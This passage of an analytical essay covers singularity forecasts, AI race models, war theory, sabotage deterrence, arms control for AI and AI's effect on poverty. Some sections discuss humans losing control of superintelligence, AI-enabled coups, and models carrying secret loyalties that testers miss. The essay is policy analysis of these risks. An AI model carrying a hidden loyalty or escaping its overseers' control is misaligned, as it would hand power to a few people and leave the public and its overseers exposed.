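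The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled the list Kurzweil used, also expected a slowdown. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argued that growth in nature follows S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off. Modis fitted both shapes to his milestones. The exponential predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, each as important as the internet or nuclear energy, while the S-curve predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reported that none of the five had appeared.

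This counts against the exponential, but the S-curve has not predicted events especially well either. AI that speeds up its own development is a strong candidate for the next milestone, and it has arrived years before 2033. Modis also used an S-curve to conclude that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it is now above 90 per cent. Early data are a poor guide to where an S-curve will level off.

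Both curves may be an illusion. People remember many recent events and few distant ones, so anyone who lists the most important events in history will put them closer together near the present. Modis raised this possibility after an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on his list. Korotayev was impressed that two researchers with different sources arrived at the same curve, but both compiled their lists looking back from around 2000. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams tried something similar, and one of his calculations put the singular point in 1921.

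Korotayev has nevertheless come to see the dates as significant for AI. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 "close to one", because those years coincide with the end of the evolutionary curve. They expect 15 to 20 years in which humanity could take different paths, and hope a symbiosis of people and AI will lead to a good one. Their date may prove right, but the coincidence is a poor reason to believe it. Measurements of what AI systems can do, such as those behind the AI Futures Project's forecast, are much better evidence than the spacing of events since the origin of life.

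### The silence of the cosmos

Nazaretyan suspected that civilisations everywhere face the same test. He proposed a natural selection of planets, in which only civilisations whose restraint keeps up with their power spread into space, and perhaps only one does. The others may have destroyed themselves, which he thought could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations in such a vast universe.

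He also considered the darker possibility that minds need an enemy to feel united, and that sport, films and computer games satisfy the appetite for conflict only for a while. If every intelligent species is like this, physics allows intelligent beings to control almost anything except themselves, so no species survives for long and we detect no signals from other civilizations.

The silence is weak evidence for either idea. The number of civilisations we could see depends on how many planets are suitable, how often life begins on them, how often it becomes intelligent, and how long intelligent species last. If any of these is small enough, we will see none. Nazaretyan himself considered the origin of a living cell so improbable that it had probably happened only once, with meteorites carrying life to other planets. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord calculated that, given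 how little scientists know about the early steps, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe, in which case there were no other civilisations to destroy themselves.

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is even weaker evidence about the dangers of AI. A civilisation that destroyed itself in a nuclear war would leave nothing for astronomers to see, but one that lost control of a superintelligence might leave machines that spread through the galaxy, and nobody has seen any such machines.

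### Nazaretyan's pessimism

In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation an even chance of surviving the century. Nazaretyan agreed at the time, but by 2017 he considered that estimate "too optimistic". He thought that victory in the Cold War had made American leaders euphoric, and that the taste for small victorious wars had since spread to other regions. He believed the situation began to worsen in 2011. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the record number of conflicts in 2025 suggest that he was right that the situation was getting worse, but one correct forecast cannot establish a law of history.

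Nazaretyan considered nuclear war much less likely than in the 1950s and 1960s. He worried less about a world war like those of the twentieth century than about cheap new technologies that fanatics or fools could use to cause mass destruction. That worry is a problem for his own theory, because R describes a whole culture. If one person in a million wants to kill everybody and can do so, it hardly helps that everyone else has become gentler.

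In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some future invention may make mass destruction so easy that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Both men thought that technology could outrun society's ability to control it, but Nazaretyan looked mainly to people's values for a remedy and Bostrom to institutions. Bostrom's version is easier to test, since one can ask whether a particular government could stop a particular kind of attack. Its obvious drawback is that the surveillance he had in mind could help a tyrant.

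Nazaretyan's equations do not include poverty. He thought modern technology could already overcome material shortages, and he blamed the hunger that remains largely on war, blockades and corruption. He saw the central problem as the habit of dividing the world into "them" and "us", which he considered suicidal for societies with modern weapons. For most of history, tribes, religions and nations have kept the peace among their own members partly by directing hostility at outsiders.

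He took psychological experiments and the arms control agreements of the 1960s as evidence that a common cause can unite people as well as a common enemy can. To spread this idea, he proposed an international programme of clubs, public universities and courses for politicians. He thought it could be fully under way within about a year, although by his own account the moral response to iron weapons had taken centuries.

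## How could rivalry between states turn a singularity into a catastrophe?

Nazaretyan blamed disasters on cultures that lack restraint, but rivals can also cause them when each responds sensibly to what it expects the others to do. If a singularity begins while states are still in conflict, they could neglect safety to finish first, or go to war to stop a rival from finishing. Even without a war, the people who control the winning system could use it to take power.

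### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between teams to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

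A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team then gains e. But one of n equal teams would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

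s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ set at 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity e | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

More enmity makes winning more valuable, and more competitors make each team less likely to win without taking risks. The race is safer when μ is larger, because a larger μ means that skill matters more relative to recklessness. If μ is 2, two teams take full precautions even if they are bitter enemies.

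More information can raise the risk of disaster. If two bitter enemies each learn their own capability and μ is 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by taking risks. If they also learn each other's capability, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by their enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (e = 1), that level is 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to overtake by being reckless.

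Extra teams can also reduce the danger in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Nobody can measure μ or e for real laboratories, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also left out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. But the model shows that teams can accept a high risk of disaster even when they all understand the danger and none wants a disaster.

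### Are the United States and China racing?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the superpowers would carry three risks. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of the AI. Arms races have always involved the first two risks, but the third is new. A race would leave less time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety.

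Governments might even knowingly risk losing control of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could similarly "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In the race model, such officials have an e close to 1.

Honest mistakes add to the danger, because the least cautious party decides for everyone. Suppose five governments each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries to develop AI with general human-level abilities.

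American politicians talk as if a race to superintelligence is under way, and Rendall and colleagues worry that this could persuade China to start one. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that Washington has loosened its export controls and let Nvidia sell China some powerful chips, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do.

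Commercial competition gives companies a reason to hurry even without a rivalry with China. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that commercial rivals already cut corners on safety. Peace between states would therefore remove only part of the problem.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to race because a comfortable lead would let it slow down for safety at the critical moment. The model partly supports him, since a leader can be more careful when its lead is public. But the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and trying to extend the lead could bring China into the race. Rendall and colleagues add that he seemed to assume China would not attack before the United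 States had finished.

### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War is expensive, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each can expect to gain 30 from a war (half of 100, minus 20), so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than 30. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave three reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

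The first is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have reasons to bluff. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan had a better idea of how their armies in the Far East compared. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had boasted of its strength, and proof would have revealed its plans. The tsar's advisers therefore refused to compromise with a country they thought would not dare to attack.

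Fearon's second answer is a commitment problem. Both sides would like a deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. His third answer is that some things, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He found this less convincing because states can usually compensate the loser with something else, take turns or even draw lots.

AI creates plenty of private information. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show which algorithms run inside it or how capable they are. In her volume with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps considers this uncertainty the main danger and suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. That seems to contradict the race model, in which information makes teams more reckless, but both could be right. Openness might prevent a war that begins by miscalculation and also show a laggard that it can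 win only by taking risks.

The commitment problem gets worse when power shifts quickly. Suppose that state A is growing stronger than state B, and that they divide some benefit every year. Fearon showed that B will attack now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war this year and p₂ is its chance from next year on. The discount factor δ is how much B values a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. The harm war does to B is c, measured in years of the disputed benefit.

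Suppose the benefit is worth 10 a year and δ is 0.9, which makes the whole future stream worth 100 today. As before, A's chance of winning is 50 per cent and war reduces B's payoff by 20 (so c is 2), which means that B can expect 30 if it attacks. If A's chance will rise to 60 per cent next year, A can then demand so much that B's share from that point on is worth only 18 today. Even if A hands over all of this year's benefit to avoid war, B gets just 28, so it does better by attacking. The same is true if A's chance will rise to anything above about 58 per cent. Both would prefer to split everything equally for ever, which is worth 50 to each, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep that promise.

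A state may attack a rising rival because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubted that this alone caused the First World War, but he thought it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

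Superintelligence could produce the fastest shift of power in history. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory of war to this shift. It estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone built superintelligence. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking a treaty. Even if its leaders sincerely offered to share the wealth, a rival would have to rely on their goodwill.

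In the example, the threat of nuclear war would deter B from attacking, however far power shifts. If the damage to B from war would exceed 40, B does better by taking 10 this year and nothing afterwards, and a nuclear war would do far more damage. But leaders may imagine something much worse than getting nothing, such as permanent subjugation. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, when the shift in power was much smaller.

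### Can threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten one another's AI projects and think this could prevent a race. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. The idea is that a state would not try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals could begin with spying and secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

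This idea depends on the milder steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if companies learn to protect their systems against hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only option left, a dangerously unstable situation. In their later article with Rendall, they question whether the threat is believable. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture a leader bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

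Even a successful attack might only cause a delay, because a superpower could spread its computing over many more sites than Amazon had in the Gulf. The attacker would also have to decide when to strike without a signal as clear as a missile launch, because a rival's researchers could start an intelligence explosion with no visible change outside their building.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the critics by arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If threats of sabotage will be made anyway, governments should try to make them less likely to end in war. That is a good reason to plan for such threats, but it doesn't show that they would deter anyone. A government that expects sabotage may abandon its project, or may hide it and work faster.

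Fearon himself is less worried that superintelligence would overturn the nuclear balance. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons at once. The attacker could not rehearse in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, a country without superintelligence has less to fear and less reason to strike first. But Karl Mueller, of the research organisation RAND, stresses in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still start a war.

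According to a commentary from LawAI, an institute for law and AI, winning the AI race may be worth less than the competing states think. If AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if AI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins.

Governments could also make a rival's breakthrough less decisive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled forces. In Fearon's formula, this would lower p₂, giving the weaker side less reason to attack without requiring it to trust anyone's promises.

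### Maven in the war on Iran

The war on Iran has shown how AI can speed up fighting. The US military's Maven system, which Palantir supplies, uses AI to help find targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages about one every 86 seconds, though many people were working at once.

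One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab, and the cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

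Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. Minab is therefore not a proven case of AI error. But such a pace makes careful checks of each target harder, and if even Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what its model did, a foreign inspector would have little chance of finding out.

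In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army college, predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for human minds and commanders would leave most decisions to machines (Bariiev, 2025, *The Singularity Warfare*). Rendall and colleagues fear that the same pressure for speed could lead states to automate nuclear launches. A weaker state might be especially tempted if it thought a first strike would leave its leaders no time to respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", for such a case.

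### Who would control the winner's AI?

Even if a country won the race, avoided war and kept its AI under control, its citizens could lose their freedom. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for many people to obey. An army of machines might not refuse orders, as people sometimes do. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

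Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways to gain such obedience. A head of government could commission AI systems that are loyal to him instead of to the law. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems that testers miss. Or a handful of people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else can counter.

Rivalry between states makes all of this easier, because a government that fears a foreign enemy has reasons to put its best AI into one secret project, give it military powers and dismiss objections as disloyal. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point against Aschenbrenner, who feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. They argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence might protect Americans from a Chinese dictator but could also create a dictator at home.

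The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is partly about who may limit what a military AI does. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

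Both sides raise a real concern about concentrated power. If a company can change the behaviour of a model that an army depends on, its executives have power that no voter gave them. The extreme case would be a model secretly loyal to them. But if the government can punish a supplier for refusing to help with mass surveillance, other suppliers will be less likely to refuse. Davidson and his colleagues want both companies and governments to accept limits, such as AI that will not help anyone stage a coup and outside audits for hidden loyalties. During a war, a government can more easily reject such limits by saying that they endanger its soldiers.

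### Agreements between enemies

Reducing these dangers may not require ending the rivalry, since enemies have often agreed to deal with particular dangers while remaining enemies. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The following June, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline, although they continued to aim nuclear missiles at each other.

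In May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, President Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow. The treaty strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each country deliberately left itself open to retaliation, so neither had to fear that the other would soon be able to attack safely. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the treaty as a precedent for AI. It also shows a way around Fearon's commitment problem. A state's promise to behave well once it is dominant is hard to believe, but rivals can agree not to become dominant and watch each other for cheating.

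The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew. The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The United States and China have already reached one such understanding about AI. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the United States was restricting chip sales to China at the time. The two countries evidently did not have to resolve their wider conflicts before agreeing, though neither can check whether the other has kept its word.

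These cases suggest that a singularity could go well even if humanity has not ended war. But the hotline came only after a crisis that could have killed millions, and the ABM Treaty took more than two years to negotiate. If AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, governments may not have that long.

### What inspectors would have to see

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who also wrote for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why AI is harder to inspect than missiles. The same AI often has both civilian and military uses, and it is spread throughout a country's economy. An inspection close enough to catch cheating would also reveal military and commercial secrets, so governments will refuse it. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

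What inspectors would need to see depends on the promise. An agreement that no country will make a secret attempt to build superintelligence would require at least three kinds of evidence:

- Where the advanced chips are. Factories could record each sale, and satellites can spot large data centres, but smuggled chips or a hidden site would spoil the count.
- What the chips are doing. The same machines can answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI researchers, and from outside the two may look alike.
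- What the resulting models can do. Inspectors would have to test models that a company has not released, without being able to steal them.

Counting chips also becomes less useful as software improves. If developers need only a third as many chips each year to build a system of the same ability, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 3,700 in three years. Rendall and colleagues expect ordinary hardware to be enough eventually, at which point an agreement based on chips would stop working.

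Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out inspections, since a machine could examine a rival's secrets, report only whether it found a violation, and then be erased. But both countries would have to trust that the machine had no hidden loyalties.

Vaynman and Volpe would give up on controlling AI in general and try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require distinct hardware or verifiable markings for military systems and reward members with access to valuable markets. This might reduce the risk of mistaking a civilian project for a weapon, but it would do little about a company whose unmarked civilian AI is approaching superintelligence.

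States would not need inspectors to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that states have the same reason to share solutions to the alignment problem, since nobody gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI do what its owners want also makes it more useful to them, including in war, whereas a lock did not make a Soviet warhead more powerful.

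## Would a singularity end war and poverty?

Suppose states get through the dangers of a race, and superintelligence arrives under the control of well-meaning people. Writers have promised for at least twenty years that it could then end war and poverty, though later writers attach more conditions.

### The promise and its conditions

Kurzweil (2006) made the boldest version of this claim in *Reinventing Humanity*. He expected nanotechnology, which builds objects molecule by molecule, to let people make almost any physical product on demand, so that "world hunger and poverty will be solved, and pollution will vanish". He did not discuss who would own the machines, presumably because he thought distribution would hardly matter if goods cost almost nothing.

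Kurzweil also predicted that the effects of nanotechnology would be "widespread and obvious" by the mid to late 2020s, and that AI would begin to overtake human intelligence at the end of the 2030s. AI is well ahead of his schedule, but nobody has a machine that assembles food from molecules, so a superintelligence built in the next few years would still depend on farms, mines and lorries.

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *The Independent* that eradicating war, disease and poverty "would be high on anyone's list" of what people might achieve with AI. They presented this as a wish rather than a forecast. They warned that creating AI might also be the last event in human history, and that its effects would depend first on who controls it and later on whether anyone can. Erden (2025), in *Evolution,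 Future of AI, and Singularity*, defines a singularity as a process that resolves many material problems, often within days or weeks, but this definition isn't evidence that such a process will happen.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) was less confident that AI could fix poverty and inequality than that it could invent new technologies, because economies depend on human decisions and because corruption and poverty feed each other. He guessed that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of "powerful AI". He also described a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He calculated that this would raise output per head in Sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to China's present level in five to ten years.

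This calculation is slightly optimistic. Ten years of growth at 20 per cent would multiply an economy by 6.2. With a constant population, that would raise output per head from $2,000 to $12,400, slightly less than China's today. But the region's population is growing by about 2.5 per cent a year, so output per head would be below $10,000. Even that would be astonishing, since the East Asian economies Amodei cites as a precedent grew by about 10 per cent a year. He stressed that such growth would not happen by default.

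He promised much less about war. He saw "no strong reason" to think that AI would favour peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict.

Amodei's writing this year shows more concern about who will get the money. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he still expects very fast growth but fears that wealth will gather in Silicon Valley, which could leave the rest of the world behind. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he feared that the economy would get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Amodei runs a company that sells AI, which gives him a reason to talk up its benefits, so his doubts deserve more attention than his hopes.

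### What it would cost to end extreme poverty now

Superintelligence is the obvious remedy for poverty if people stay poor because nobody is clever enough to help them, but less so if the world already knows how to help and doesn't pay for it. A recent estimate of what that help would cost helps to show which is the case.

Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, asked how much cash governments would have to give poor households. It is hard to know which households are poor, because consumption surveys typically reach at most one person in 10,000. Officials usually rely on clues they can check cheaply, such as what a house is built of. Sahoo and colleagues used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people, to train algorithms that set each household's payment from clues like these.

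Bringing the poverty rate down to 1 per cent in each of those countries would cost $211 billion a year. Paying everyone there a basic income equal to the poverty line would cost about five times as much. Reaching 1 per cent worldwide would cost an estimated $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of world output. These estimates use an older poverty line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. The current $3.00 line raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 per cent. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, the worldwide cost would be about $500 billion a year, a little under half a per cent of output. A rate of 1 per cent would still leave some 80 million people in extreme poverty.

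Rich countries could afford this. The $304 billion is an eighth of what the world spends on alcohol and less than half of what the four big technology companies are investing this year. Foreign aid from the OECD countries came to 0.21 per cent of world output in 2023 and has fallen sharply since. In a survey early this year, 73.5 per cent of people in nine OECD countries supported giving 0.5 per cent of their countries' output to poor countries' governments, but people may support aid in a survey without being willing to pay for it.

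Better information would still reduce the cost a great deal. If officials knew exactly how much each household consumed, they could lift everyone to the older line for 0.08 per cent of world output, less than half of what rich countries already gave in aid. More than two-thirds of the 0.28 per cent is therefore needed only because officials don't know exactly who is poor. AI has so far helped only slightly with this. In Togo, adding data from satellite images to the survey clues lowered the cost by 6 per cent, while using the images alone raised it by 18 per cent. A machine that could accurately measure what hundreds of millions of families consume would also be a powerful surveillance tool.

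The estimate has other limits. The money would have to arrive every year, and most poor countries could not raise it themselves, because the average cost in the 34 countries is 16 per cent of national output. Foreign money on that scale could push up their currencies and hurt their exporters. The household data are from 2009 for Sudan and 2014 for Yemen, before the wars that ruined both countries. Cash also cannot feed people in a besieged town if there is no food to buy.

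The main obstacle to ending poverty is distribution, and the second is information. Superintelligence could lower the cost and make rich countries so much richer that they would hardly notice paying it, but somebody would still have to decide to pay.

### AI in classrooms, shops and clinics

AI could also help people earn more, learn more or stay healthy, which would reduce the need for payments. Researchers have begun to test this in poor countries, with mixed results.

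The World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in mid-2024. About 800 first-year senior secondary students took part in the study (Vota, 2025, *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*). Students randomly assigned to the programme practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while teachers supervised. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) found that the programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. On a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

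BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported this as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That conversion implies that a normal year there adds only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the figure reflects slow progress in the schools as much as the chatbot's effect. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from additional hours with a teacher present.

Business advice had a less even effect. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. After five months the adviser had made no difference on average. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15 per cent better, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. An early version of the paper suggested that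 the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. Owners with no savings also have less room to recover from bad advice.

The most thorough tests were at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read the warning after a red signal before they could continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had it. Among patients who answered follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians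 had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the people who wrote that study worked for Penda or OpenAI, so a randomised trial was welcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* this year, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for two weeks. According to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of cases with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. The tool therefore brought no measurable reduction in treatment failure, although clinicians who used it kept better notes and made better treatment plans.

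The tool may still be useful despite the trial's results. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases are too rare to affect the totals much. If each group had about 4,850 patients, a failure rate of 2.0 per cent would mean 97 failures per group. Preventing 16 per cent of them would have spared about 16 people, a difference that chance could easily hide.

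All of these studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and today's are far more capable. A better model might have helped the weaker shopkeepers and caught more errors, but it would not provide a surgeon if the infant needed one.

### Who uses AI

Most of the poorest people don't use AI. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reported that about two-thirds of people in some high-income countries use AI tools, compared with about 5 per cent in many low-income ones. The UNDP warned that AI could reverse the recent narrowing of the gap between rich and poor countries.

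Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North had used AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 per cent in the Global South. This gap is smaller than UNDP's, partly because the southern group includes middle-income countries such as Brazil and India, but it had grown by almost a percentage point in six months. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own data in September 2025. Where income per head was 1 per cent higher, people used Claude about 0.7 per cent more, and Nigeria's use was a fifth of the level expected for its working-age population.

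Amodei points out that mobile phones spread through Sub-Saharan Africa because people wanted to buy them, which gives some reason to expect the poor to catch up. Anyone with a smartphone can already use a chatbot, but many of the poorest people lack electricity at home or speak languages in which AI models perform badly.

### Why slow tasks hold back growth

Universal access would not bring sudden wealth either. Even Amodei believes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) connects this line with bottlenecks in the physical world. Crops take months to ripen no matter how clever the farmer's adviser is. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued more generally in 2017 that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

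Suppose that tasks nobody can speed up take a share s of the time needed to produce something, and that AI makes all the other tasks k times faster. The same work now takes s + (1 − s)/k of the old time, so output rises by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of slow tasks (s) | Other tasks 10 times faster | Other tasks 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
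| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If tasks that stay slow take up 40 per cent of the time, making the other tasks ten times faster speeds up the work as a whole by a factor of 2.2, and making them a thousand times faster raises that only to 2.5. The share of slow tasks is probably high in poor countries. In Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, about half of workers farm, mostly by hand.

The amount of slow work could fall, because robots could take over much of the manual work and a clever design can avoid a slow task altogether. Amodei gives the example of malaria. Health workers now have to treat people each time they catch it, but a single-dose vaccine would need only one visit per person. These changes also take time, because somebody has to build the robots and test the vaccine. The slow tasks are therefore a strong objection to Erden's timeline of days or weeks, but a much weaker one to Amodei's timeline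 of a decade.

They are also weaker reasons to doubt an end to extreme poverty than to doubt explosive growth. A person who lives on $2.20 a day needs 36 per cent more to reach the $3.00 line, and even the gain in the bottom row of the table would be enough, as long as it goes to that person.

### What the owners of AI would have to do

Some of the benefits would reach the poor without anyone planning it. If AI makes medicines, fertiliser and advice cheaper, people who buy them gain. But most poor people live by selling their labour or their crops, and cheap machines could lower the price of both. South Korea and China escaped mass poverty partly by exporting goods made by low-paid factory workers. Amodei concedes that automation may make this path harder for countries that have not yet industrialised.

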